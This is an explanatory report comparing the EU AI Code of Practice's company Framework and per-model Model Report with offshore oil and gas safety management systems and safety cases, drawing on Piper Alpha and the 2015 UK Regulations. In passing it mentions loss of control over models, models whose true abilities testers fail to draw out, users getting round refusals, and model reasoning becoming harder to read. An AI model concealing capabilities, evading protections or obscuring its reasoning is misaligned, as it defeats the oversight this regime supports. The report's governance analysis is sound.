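# The EU AI Code's safety framework and model reports compared with safety management systems and safety cases

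## The Code's two documents, and what safety management systems and safety cases are

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that the European Union offers to companies building general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its Safety and Security chapter (the Code) concerns only the most advanced of these models and the large-scale harm they might cause. A provider, meaning a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, promises on signing the Code to write two kinds of document. One is a Safety and Security Framework for the whole company, which describes how it assesses, accepts and reduces risk. The other is a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, which gives the regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, the company's reasons for judging that model's risks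 acceptable.

Offshore oil and gas companies and railways have long had a similar arrangement. They run a safety management system for their operations as a whole, and they write a safety case, or something like it, for a particular platform, piece of equipment or change. If the Code's two documents serve the same purposes as a management system and a safety case, AI companies and the AI Office can borrow methods that older industries have spent decades correcting. If they do not, the resemblance could lead people to assume that a Model Report has rigour or legal force that it lacks. Few authors have compared the two designs directly, so much of the comparison has to come from reading the legal texts side by side.

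### Safety management systems and safety cases

A safety management system is the organisation, responsibilities, procedures and resources by which a company controls its hazards. In a company that runs thirty public swimming pools, for example, the system covers how many lifeguards each session needs, who trains them, how often staff test the water, who has the authority to close a pool, and what happens after a near-drowning. These arrangements apply at all thirty pools for as long as the company trades. An inspector would check whether they suit the hazards of swimming pools, and then whether staff follow them.

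A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why one particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Suppose the same company installs a wave machine at one pool. Its safety case might open with the claim that the machine is safe enough for children over eight, at most forty at a time, with three lifeguards on duty. Smaller claims support that one: no child can get a hand into the intake, the lifeguards can see the bottom of the pool while the waves run, and the water settles within ten seconds once a lifeguard presses the stop button. Each needs its own evidence, such as the maker's drawings, a trial with divers on the pool floor, or a log of timed stops. The argument covers only that machine in that pool under those conditions, so the company would have to make it again if it wanted to allow sixty children or use only two lifeguards.

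The argument that the wave machine is safe depends on the lifeguards knowing their job, and the management system has to ensure that they do. But a well-run company can still buy a dangerous machine, and its general procedures alone would not show whether this one is safe.

The term "safety case" has a second, legal sense. As an argument, a safety case can be written for any system, whether or not a law requires it, and its quality depends on its claims and evidence. In offshore law, the safety case is also a document that the duty holder, the operator or owner of an installation, must submit to the regulator, and the installation may not operate unless the regulator accepts it. The quality of the argument and its legal effect are separate matters, so anyone who asks whether a Model Report is a safety case has to ask both whether it contains an argument of the right kind and whether any regulator's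 decision depends on it. The Code's wording does not settle either question, since its ten commitments use neither "safety case" nor "safety management system".

### The Code's legal standing

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is binding, and the Code is one way to comply with its Article 55, which applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission explains that the Act currently presumes high-impact capabilities in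 any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

Article 55, in activeMind.legal's reprint, requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, to track and report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. It also lets them rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard with legal effect) is published. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, serves that purpose. Nine independent experts wrote the chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its opening objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

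Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 by other means. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, such a provider must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

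In September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was not on the list. xAI had also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. Providers can opt out of a chapter, and the Commission gives no breakdown by chapter for the other 21, so the number of companies bound by the Safety and Security chapter is uncertain. Companies with no systemic-risk model may also sign it, but probably only a small number of companies need it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs say they drafted the text assuming that 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk obligations.

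For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put everything in place. That period ended on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). It can also impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

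### The Framework

The Code has ten commitments, each of which breaks down into numbered measures. Measure 1.1 fixes what goes into a Framework. It starts with a high-level description of the processes by which the provider assesses and reduces systemic risk, including those it has planned and not yet put in place. Samwald and colleagues then add more specific contents:

- the trigger points at which the provider will run an extra, lighter round of tests, for example after a certain amount of training computation, at a new stage of development, or when more users gain access
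- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, with a justification of them
- the safety and security measures it would need at each level of risk
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that passes the highest level any of its models has reached so far, with the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate
- whether outsiders, governments included, have any influence on the decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process
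- who in the company is responsible for what
- how the provider will update the Framework itself.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has sections on monitoring a model after release, the allocation of responsibility, and what the developer's Model Reports will contain and when it will update them. So the company-wide framework also sets the rules for writing the model-specific reports.

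#### Acceptance criteria and the safety margin

The acceptance criteria matter most, and Measure 4.1 governs them. The provider defines risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. A tier is a level of capability, to which the provider may add other measures, such as a model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or an estimate of the risk. For example, one tier for biological risk might begin where a model substantially helps a novice make a weapon. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached.

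A provider must use tiers for the four risks specified in an appendix to the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, it may use another kind of criterion where tiers are unsuitable.

The provider must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable, and justify how this use ensures that the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 gives no figures, such as a maximum probability of disaster or a maximum number of deaths. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies categorise their own risk levels and decide what counts as acceptable. It argues that thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent, but are hard to define for every risk while AI risk management is so young.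 Martino Lena is more critical, arguing that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies. Both descriptions fit the text, though providers must justify their criteria and the Office can question their justifications.

When the provider applies the criteria, the Code requires it to leave a safety margin that accounts for three sources of uncertainty. First, the risk itself may grow, for example because a model becomes more capable after the assessment. Second, the assessment may be wrong. For example, testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do (under-elicitation), so that the measured score falls below the model's true ability. Third, the protections may fail, because users find ways round them or somebody switches them off. The provider again decides the size of the margin, which must be appropriate for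 the risk.

#### The full risk assessment

Measure 1.2 sets out a full assessment in four steps. A provider must complete it at least before placing a model on the market, and again if certain events occur later.

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model. It draws up a list of candidates, takes into account what it knows about this model and similar ones, examines the nature and sources of each risk, and adds the four risks in the appendix whatever the list shows. For every risk it develops scenarios of how harm could come about.

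2. The provider analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records, market analyses and expert interviews. It evaluates the model with at least state-of-the-art methods, which can range from question sets to red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave) and trials of how much a model helps human users. It builds a risk model on the scenarios, and it estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be as loose as the word "moderate" or as tight as a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros.

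3. The provider applies its acceptance criteria, margin included, and decides whether the risks are acceptable.

4. If they are not, the provider adds safety or security mitigations and goes back to the first step.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures to make them acceptable before it proceeds, including, as necessary, holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The measure also applies where the provider can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon cease to be acceptable. Because it covers development, the commitment can apply long before any customer sees the model.

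A full assessment takes a lot of work, and the Code does not expect a provider to run one every week. Between assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at its trigger points, monitors models already on the market, and takes account of serious incidents. If any of these gives cause for concern, the provider widens or deepens the assessment, up to running a new full one. It can reuse the parts of earlier work that are still appropriate.

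#### Responsibilities and the yearly assessment

Commitment 8, the part of the Code that most resembles the organisational side of a management system, distinguishes four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising how the company handles systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping and watching those who own the risks. Assurance means telling the supervisory board, or a similar independent body, whether the arrangements are adequate.

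The Code describes one way to allocate responsibility for risk, and a provider that adopts it is presumed compliant. A committee of the supervisory board has oversight. Executives who run the business activities that may produce risk, such as the head of research, own the resulting risks. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how those risks are managed. Samwald and colleagues specify that this executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may produce the risk. An internal audit function supports whoever provides assurance, with outside auditors where appropriate. Smaller companies can meet the commitment with simpler arrangements.

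People responsible for managing risk need staff and authority to do it, so Measure 8.2 covers money, people, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture. Its indicators of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission treats Measure 8.1, on the four responsibilities, as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification, and notes that all three measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. This officially links the Code to those industries on who is responsible for risk, but the link does not extend to the Model Report.

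Under Measure 1.3, the provider also has to assess its own Framework at least once every 12 months. It assesses adequacy by asking whether the processes suit the risks of its models, given how it builds and sells them now and expects to over the next 12 months. It assesses adherence by asking whether it has followed the Framework since the last assessment, where it has not and why, and what it must do to keep following it. If the provider finds a risk of future lapses, it makes a plan to correct this. The pool inspector applies almost the same two tests, whether the arrangements are suitable and whether anyone follows them, but here the provider inspects itself.

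### The Model Report

Commitment 7 covers the Model Report. Measure 7.1 first requires the provider to outline the model's architecture and describe how the model was trained and on what data, its capabilities and propensities, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do), and how it differs from the provider's other models. The provider must also list the versions on offer and explain how the risks and protections vary between them. It must describe how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models.

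It also provides a statement of how the developer intends the model to behave, often called a model specification. This covers the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority when they conflict, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the standing text a developer gives the model before any user's request.

#### Reasons for proceeding

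Measure 7.2 matters more to the comparison with safety cases than any other clause in the Code. In it, Samwald and colleagues call for "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", with details of the safety margins. The provider must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside parties had any input.

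In the pool example, the second of these requirements corresponds to writing down that the argument fails above forty children. For a model, a condition might be that users gain access to a tool that raises its performance on hacking tasks, or that somebody publishes a reliable way to get past its refusals. Listing such a condition commits the provider in advance. If the condition occurs, that is a ground for revising the report, so the provider cannot easily dismiss it as irrelevant.

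#### The evidence

Measure 7.3 governs the evidence. The provider describes how it identified the risks, the results of its risk modelling, and its estimates of probability and severity. It explains the uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into larger systems. It also compares the risks with protections in place to those of the fully elicited model, meaning a model whose full abilities testers have tried to draw out. The comparison shows how much of the claimed safety depends on the protections and how much on the model's inability to do harm. This matters because someone could remove the protections, while the inability would remain at least until the model improved.

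The provider must include all results of evaluations that bear on the systemic risks, and describe the tasks, the scoring, the methods used to elicit the model's abilities, and any comparison with human performance. Because a score alone is hard to interpret, the provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any particular run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. Random sampling keeps the provider from selecting only favourable examples. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

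The provider also explains how its safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its outputs, meet the Code's standard, which includes robustness against people trying to defeat them, and it describes their limitations. For security, it states a Security Goal, which names the kinds of attacker it means to keep out, and explains how its measures achieve that goal. It also reports the access and resources that its internal and any external testers had. An evaluation that finds no danger is weaker evidence of safety if, for example, the testers had only two days and a restricted version of the model.

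Under the last item of Measure 7.3, the provider outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later versions may differ in capability and behaviour, and what new protections it plans. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks for everybody. For example, a provider has to tell the AI Office if it finds a much more efficient training method or notices that its model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read. Both items mainly inform the regulator about what is coming and do little to justify the present model. The report contains a good deal of material of this kind alongside its argument for safety.

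#### Outside views, and shorter versions

Under Measure 7.4, the provider attaches any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators and reviewers keep control over publishing their findings, and including a report does not mean that the provider endorses it. The provider must explain its choice of external evaluator or, if none took part, justify the omission under the Code's conditions.

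A provider may write a single Model Report for several models if nobody could understand how one is handled without reading about the others. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. The public sees less than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2, providers publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove material that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can also ask for information beyond the Model Report. Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model reaches the market.

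### Deadlines and revisions

The two documents run on different clocks.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Confirmed within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market | Complete before the model goes on the market |
| Delivery to the AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days |
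| Delivery of updates | Within five business days of confirmation | Within five business days of confirmation, with the same possible delay |
| Redactions | None | Only where national security law requires them |
| Routine review | Assessment at least every 12 months | Updated report at least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Event that forces a review | Reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, is materially undermined | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the risks is materially undermined |

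"Confirmed" means that a document has received the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures, not that the AI Office has approved it.

A provider may delay the full report by up to 15 business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding under Measure 7.2 and the wider developments under Measure 7.5, but it need not contain the evidence under Measure 7.3. A model can therefore be on sale for up to three weeks while the AI Office has the provider's argument that the model is safe but few or none of the test results the argument relies on.

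Several kinds of event can undermine the justification in a Model Report, including some that don't change the model itself. Samwald and colleagues give four examples: a material change in the model's capabilities, through further training or access to new tools; a material change in how people use it; a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model; and new research showing that the original tests missed something. If the provider undermined the justification by deliberately altering the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before putting the altered version on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", with no set number of days.

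The six-month rule applies only to models that are among the provider's most capable on the market, and it has three exceptions. The provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, which will rarely be the case for a company that keeps adjusting its leading model. It can also skip the update if another model will replace this one as the provider's most capable within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk when compared with a reference model that meets conditions in the Code's appendix.

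Every revision of either document comes with a version number, a date and a record of what changed and why. The AI Office can therefore see, for instance, whether a company loosened a criterion shortly before releasing a model that would have failed the old one.

### How the Model Report applies the Framework

Measure 4.1 links the two documents. The provider sets out and justifies its acceptance criteria in the Framework, then uses the Model Report to justify why a particular model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires.

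Suppose a provider is worried about models that help people carry out cyberattacks. In its Framework, it defines three tiers by performance on a set of hacking tasks. It commits to monitoring users and restricting access once a model reaches the second tier, and explains why it considers the risk acceptable with those protections as long as the model stays below the third. It also names the executive who owns the risk and the one who monitors it. The provider settles all of this before anyone tests the next model.

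When that model is ready, the provider tests it and finds it has reached the second tier. The Model Report contains the test results, sample runs, a description of the monitoring and access rules, and the reasons for thinking the model is far enough below the third tier. That margin must allow for the chance that the testers did not elicit everything the model can do. The provider also states in the report that this justification no longer holds if users can attach a certain kind of software tool to the model.

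Six weeks after release, an outside developer publishes such a tool. This meets one of the listed conditions, so the provider has to carry out a new full assessment and revise the Model Report. If the new tests put the model in the third tier, the provider has to strengthen the protections, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the tasks behind the tiers misrepresented what models can do with ordinary tools, the provider also has grounds to doubt the adequacy of its criteria, and Measure 1.3 then calls for an early assessment of the Framework.

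The division is less clean in the Code's text than the case suggests. A Framework is a company document, but the provider writes it with particular models in mind and has to forecast when they will reach the next tier. Besides describing a model, a Model Report covers how the company reached its decision and what resources its testers had. The Code assigns setting rules to the Framework and applying them to the Model Report, and both documents contain facts about the organisation.

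A provider with lax criteria can apply them faithfully, report every result and still release a dangerous model. Its Model Report might then show no breach of the company's own rules. A critic should look for the fault in the Framework, in the few paragraphs where the provider justifies what it counts as an acceptable risk.

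## Offshore oil and gas: a company management system and an accepted safety case for each installation

Under the Code, a provider sets its rules in a Framework and applies them in a Model Report. British offshore law also separates the company's management system from the safety case for each installation, but it requires each safety case to show that the management system is adequate. This requirement was introduced after a disaster on a platform whose operator had safety procedures but did not follow them properly.

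### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On the night of 6 July 1988, an explosion on the North Sea oil and gas platform Piper Alpha started a series of fires that destroyed it. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, and most of the dead had inhaled smoke. Two men on a rescue vessel also died, and FABIG's accident database entry, *Piper Alpha Platform, North Sea, UK, 06 July 1988*, lists 167 deaths in total.

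The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. In November 1990 the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to communication failures and weak management control. Senior managers at Occidental, which ran the platform, had been too easily satisfied that it was safe, and the people on board lacked training for a major emergency.

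Occidental had safety policies, but Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported Cullen's finding that its practice was deficient. One weak point was the permit-to-work system, which requires a crew to get written permission before starting a maintenance job, so that nobody switches on equipment that somebody else has taken apart. Occidental's managers concluded that the system was working because they heard of no problems with it, even though it had already failed in an earlier accident for which a court had fined the company.

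Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults. But inspecting only equipment reveals little about how a night shift handles its permits, and Cullen thought the inspection regime put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety.

*Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the most relevant of Cullen's 106 recommendations. Cullen recommended that an operator be required to submit a safety case for each of its installations. In it, the operator should demonstrate that it has identified the major hazards and provided suitable controls, and that the safety management system "of the company and the installation" is adequate to make design and operation safe. Cullen also wanted the operator to audit regularly whether its staff followed the system, and the regulator to review a selection of those audits and carry out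 its own.

The fire pumps on Piper Alpha show why a safety case about equipment alone would not have been enough. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition in the same debate, said the inquiry had revealed that the automatic pumps were on manual control that night. A safety case that covered only equipment could have described the pumps accurately and counted them as protection, even though the way the crew ran the platform meant they would not start automatically.

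Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, called the safety management system the heart of the safety case. At the time, Barrell ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, which had taken over offshore safety on Cullen's recommendation. Barrell explained that the new regime was meant to avoid looking at pieces of hardware or single activities in isolation.

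#### Why the regulator has to accept the case

Onshore chemical plants already sent HSE a safety report under rules from 1984. *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* (Mansfield, 1992) notes that companies only had to submit these reports. Inspectors commented on reports that seemed inadequate, but they did not formally accept any report. But Cullen said a new offshore installation should not start operating until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

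Barrell gave two reasons for the difference. The first was that an onshore report only had to provide information, whereas an offshore case had to demonstrate that the operator had met certain safety objectives. It would be inconsistent to require a demonstration and then neither accept nor reject it. The second was that offshore workers deserved additional assurance because they were unusually exposed, living beside the hazard and far from help.

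Cullen wrote that the primary purpose of the safety case was for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and that demonstrating this to the regulator came second (quoted in Wendes, 1992, *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*). A company could assure itself without anybody's formal decision, so the point about consistency is not decisive. The isolation of the workers is the stronger reason, since they bear the consequences if the company's assurance is wrong.

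Wendes worked on BP's response to the report, which involved assessing 28 installations at once. BP ran its platforms as largely independent businesses, either singly or in small linked groups. It first set up a central team to produce common methods. The team peaked at around 30 full-time people in 1991. BP then passed much of the work to the platforms' own teams, because the people who operate an installation were supposed to own its safety case. So even in the first round, a company had to decide how much of the argument to make centrally and how much to leave to each platform.

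The first regulations followed in 1992. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives 30 November 1995 as the end of the transitional period, after which nobody could lawfully operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case. New versions replaced the regulations in 2005 and 2015.

### The 2015 Regulations

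The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (the 2015 Regulations). It covers the territorial sea around Great Britain and the designated continental shelf beyond. Older rules still apply to estuaries and other internal waters.

The duty holder is the operator of a production installation, such as a platform that extracts oil or gas, or the owner of a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. HSE and the Secretary of State act jointly as the regulator for oil and gas, an arrangement now known as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. Later amendments added carbon storage and hydrogen production, which HSE regulates alone.

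The regime deals with major accidents. These include any fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that causes death or serious injury, or has significant potential to do so. They also include major structural damage with the same potential, certain diving accidents, any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people, and major environmental damage resulting from most of these events. The definition excludes, for example, a fall from a ladder that injures one worker.

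#### The company's policy

Regulation 7 requires a duty holder that is a company or other organisation to write a corporate major accident prevention policy. The policy sets out the duty holder's overall aims and arrangements for controlling the risk of a major accident, and how its directors and other officers will put them into effect. Schedule 1 to the Regulations lists what the policy must address, including the officers' responsibility for keeping the policy suitable and working, formal command and control systems that include senior management, competence at all levels, safety culture, rewards for desired behaviour, and the extent and intensity of auditing.

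The duty holder must implement the policy throughout its offshore operations and monitor whether it is effective. The policy covers the company's installations outside the European Union as well as those in British waters, so it is a company-wide policy rather than one for a single platform.

#### The management system

Regulation 8 also requires the duty holder to prepare a document setting out the safety and environmental management system it uses to carry out the policy. The system must be part of how the whole company is managed, so it cannot be a separate set of manuals kept by the safety department.

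Schedule 3 lists the required topics, including roles and responsibilities and how the company identifies and evaluates major hazards, controls them in normal operation, plans for emergencies, manages change, monitors its performance, and arranges audits and reviews.

The company can choose its own approach to each listed topic, but Schedule 2 adds some substantive requirements. When preparing the policy and the system, the duty holder must plan its containment so that the failure of one barrier cannot by itself cause a major accident. It must also consider how to collect reliable data and prevent its manipulation, and pay attention to safety culture, which includes rewarding people who report near misses and protecting whistleblowers.

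#### Independent verification

Under Regulations 9 and 10, the duty holder must keep a written record of the installation's "safety and environmental-critical elements". These are the parts whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or that exist to prevent or limit one. A blast wall would qualify, as would software that shuts down a process when it detects gas. Some other emergency equipment, such as fire detectors, is subject to the same checks even if it is not listed as critical.

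An independent and competent person, the verifier, then examines these items to ensure that they are suitable to begin with and remain in good condition. The verifier looks at designs, certificates and work in progress as well as finished equipment, with testing where appropriate. The verifier reports the findings and recommends repairs, and the duty holder must take appropriate action and record it. For a production installation, the verification scheme must be in place before the design is complete, and it continues for as long as the installation does.

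Under the 2015 Regulations, verifiers are independent only if they do not consider anything for which they are or have been responsible, or anything on which their objectivity may be compromised. They must also be sufficiently independent of any management system that has been responsible for the equipment they examine.

Verifiers help draw up the verification scheme, or at least advise on it, and comment on the list of critical elements. The duty holder must record any reservations they have about either. It can still disagree with them, but the regulator can look for the record. Verifiers examine critical equipment, and the regulator still decides whether to accept the whole safety case.

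### What each safety case must demonstrate

Regulation 16 applies to every safety case. The duty holder must include enough detail to demonstrate that:

- its management system is adequate to ensure that it will comply with the relevant safety law, in matters within its control, and that it manages its contractors and subcontractors satisfactorily
- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system and reporting the results
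- it has identified all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident
- it has evaluated all major accident risks, assessed their likelihood and consequences, and taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them as the law requires.

The owner of a non-production installation must also show that it has identified the major hazards of every operation the installation can perform. This matters for a drilling rig, which may do different work in different places over its life.

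British law generally requires a company to reduce risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable. Barrell explained this as taking every safety measure unless its cost and difficulty are so disproportionate to the risk that insisting on it would be unreasonable.

Under regulation 16, an audit is a systematic assessment of whether the management system is adequate. The auditor may be an employee of the duty holder but must be independent enough of the system to be objective. Barrell expected auditors to examine both the company's standards and its performance against them. Regulation 27 requires the duty holder to record the auditor's main findings and recommendations, with a timetable for acting on them, and to keep a copy on the installation.

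The rest of the case describes a particular structure at a particular site. For a production installation, Schedule 6 requires the maximum number of people on board, the limits for safe operation, a description of the structure and plant with diagrams, and details of the weather, sea and seabed at the site. The operator must describe how people would shelter from fire, smoke or gas, how they would reach the shelter, and how they would leave the installation from there. The operator must also summarise how the workforce took part in preparing the case.

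### How the management system fits inside the safety case

The regulator receives the company's documents as part of the safety case for each installation. Schedules 6 and 7 require each case to contain a copy of the corporate policy, where the company must have one, and an adequate description of the safety and environmental management system, including the information in it that is relevant to that installation. The regulator makes its formal decision on the case, and regulations 7 and 8 do not provide for it to accept the policy or the system separately. Under regulation 16, a case is incomplete unless it shows that the management system is adequate.

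The 2015 Regulations define "management system", the term used in regulation 16, as the organisation and arrangements by which a person manages their undertaking. The demonstration is therefore not limited to the safety department. For example, whether a production manager can overrule the people responsible for maintenance is relevant to whether the system is adequate.

Suppose a company runs a large platform with 200 people on board and a small gas platform that is normally unattended. Its company-wide system requires the outgoing and incoming supervisors to go through all open permits together at each change of shift. This may work well on the large platform. On the small one, maintenance crews visit only for the day, so there is no incoming supervisor to meet. The company therefore has to explain in the small platform's safety case how it will hand over unfinished work between visits.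 The same system can be adequate for one installation and inadequate for another, which is a reason to demonstrate its adequacy for each one.

Other weaknesses would affect both platforms. If the company promotes people to supervisor without checking their competence, it cannot properly show in either safety case that its management is adequate. The regulator could refuse to accept the case for even a well-designed installation because of how its operator runs the company.

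The management system that a safety case has to justify also governs how the company's staff write and maintain the case. Under regulation 8, the document on the management system must describe how the company prepares and submits its safety cases and other legal documents, and how it arranges verification. HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, its guidance on the periodic review of safety cases, adds that the system should include the arrangements for these reviews.

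#### One case for several installations

Describing the same management system in every safety case creates repetition. In HSE's 1995 evaluation, one company complained about having to produce separate cases for installations of identical design. Regulation 17(2) now allows a single safety case to cover more than one production installation if the regulator approves in writing. Different operators can share a case if they agree on its contents and include each operator's policy and a description of each operator's management system. Regulation 18, which covers drilling rigs and other non-production installations, contains no such option.

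Thompson and Taylor, two consultants who advised on offshore safety, describe safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages, of which well over 100 can cover the management system alone. They suggest that the corporate policy and a brief summary of the system might meet Cullen's request. This seems too little, because in the words they quote, Cullen wanted the case to demonstrate that the system was adequate, and it is hard to do more than assert this in a brief summary. They are more persuasive when they argue that such a long document is of little use to people working on the platform. They propose a shorter version for the workforce and more references to documents held elsewhere.

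The demonstration can be useful despite the length. HSE's evaluation found that having to make it had led companies to review their existing arrangements and put them into a clearer framework.

### Acceptance and later changes

The operator of a new production installation must send the regulator a design notification well before it submits a safety case. The notification covers the chosen design, the alternatives the operator considered and the main ways of controlling risk. The regulator responds with any comments, which the operator must take into account in the safety case. At this stage the operator can still change the layout on paper, for example by moving the living quarters away from the gas plant.

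Under regulation 17, the operator must then send the regulator the safety case at least six months before operation begins, and the installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted it. Operation begins when the operator first uses the installation to drill a well that may release petroleum, or first brings petroleum on board through a pipeline or well, whichever is earlier. The operator also sends a statement that the list of critical elements and their maintenance scheme are or will be suitable, and must consider the verifier's reports and reservations before making it.

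Later events have their own requirements, and several also need acceptance. The regulator can set a shorter period for anything the duty holder has to send in advance.

| Event | What the duty holder or well operator sends | Deadline | Regulator's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| New production installation | Safety case | Six months before operation | Must accept the case first |
| Non-production installation arriving to operate | Safety case | Three months before it moves in those waters | Must accept the case first |
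| Material change to the current case | Revised safety case | Three months before the revision, or six weeks if it concerns a combined operation | Must accept the revisions first |
| Dismantling a fixed installation | Revised safety case | Three months before dismantling | Must accept the revisions first |
| Drilling a well | Notification | 21 days before drilling | Can object, which prevents the work |
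| Thorough review | Summary of the review | 28 days after it ends | No acceptance required |

A combined operation involves two or more installations working together in a way that could affect the risk on any of them, such as a drilling rig working alongside a platform.

#### Material changes

Regulation 24 requires the duty holder to revise the case when appropriate, which includes any material change to the installation. Revisions that materially change the case take effect only when the regulator accepts them. The duty holder sends the regulator the whole case with the changes clearly marked, and must also ask the verifier to comment on any material change.

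The 2015 Regulations do not define "material change" in general terms, but they settle a few cases. Moving a production installation to a new location or converting it to another use is a material change. Well operations are not, because they have their own notification procedure. For everything else, the duty holder must judge in the first instance whether a change is material, and a company that wants to avoid a three-month wait has a reason to decide that it isn't.

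#### Thorough reviews

Under regulation 23, the duty holder must thoroughly review the case within five years of its first acceptance, and at least every five years after that. The regulator can also order a review at any time. HSE explains that accepting a material change does not restart the five years, because HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change. The thorough review is the time to check whether the argument as a whole is still sound, since a platform might otherwise go through a dozen accepted changes without anyone doing so.

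HSE expects the team to include some people who neither operate the installation nor maintain the case, and it expects the company to consult the workers' safety representatives. HSE is most likely to order a review itself if it suspects that the case no longer matches the installation, or that the company is not running its management system as described. The second ground reflects what went wrong at Occidental.

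#### The regulator's powers after acceptance

As Thompson and Taylor write, an accepted case is accepted for the life of the installation. Under regulation 25, the regulator can still direct the duty holder to revise the case on any matter it specifies, as long as it explains why and allows at least 28 days. If it does not accept the revisions it receives, it can suspend the case, and the installation may not operate during the suspension. These powers are wider than Thompson and Taylor suggest when they write that, after acceptance, the regulator can comment only on material changes and on failures to comply with the case.

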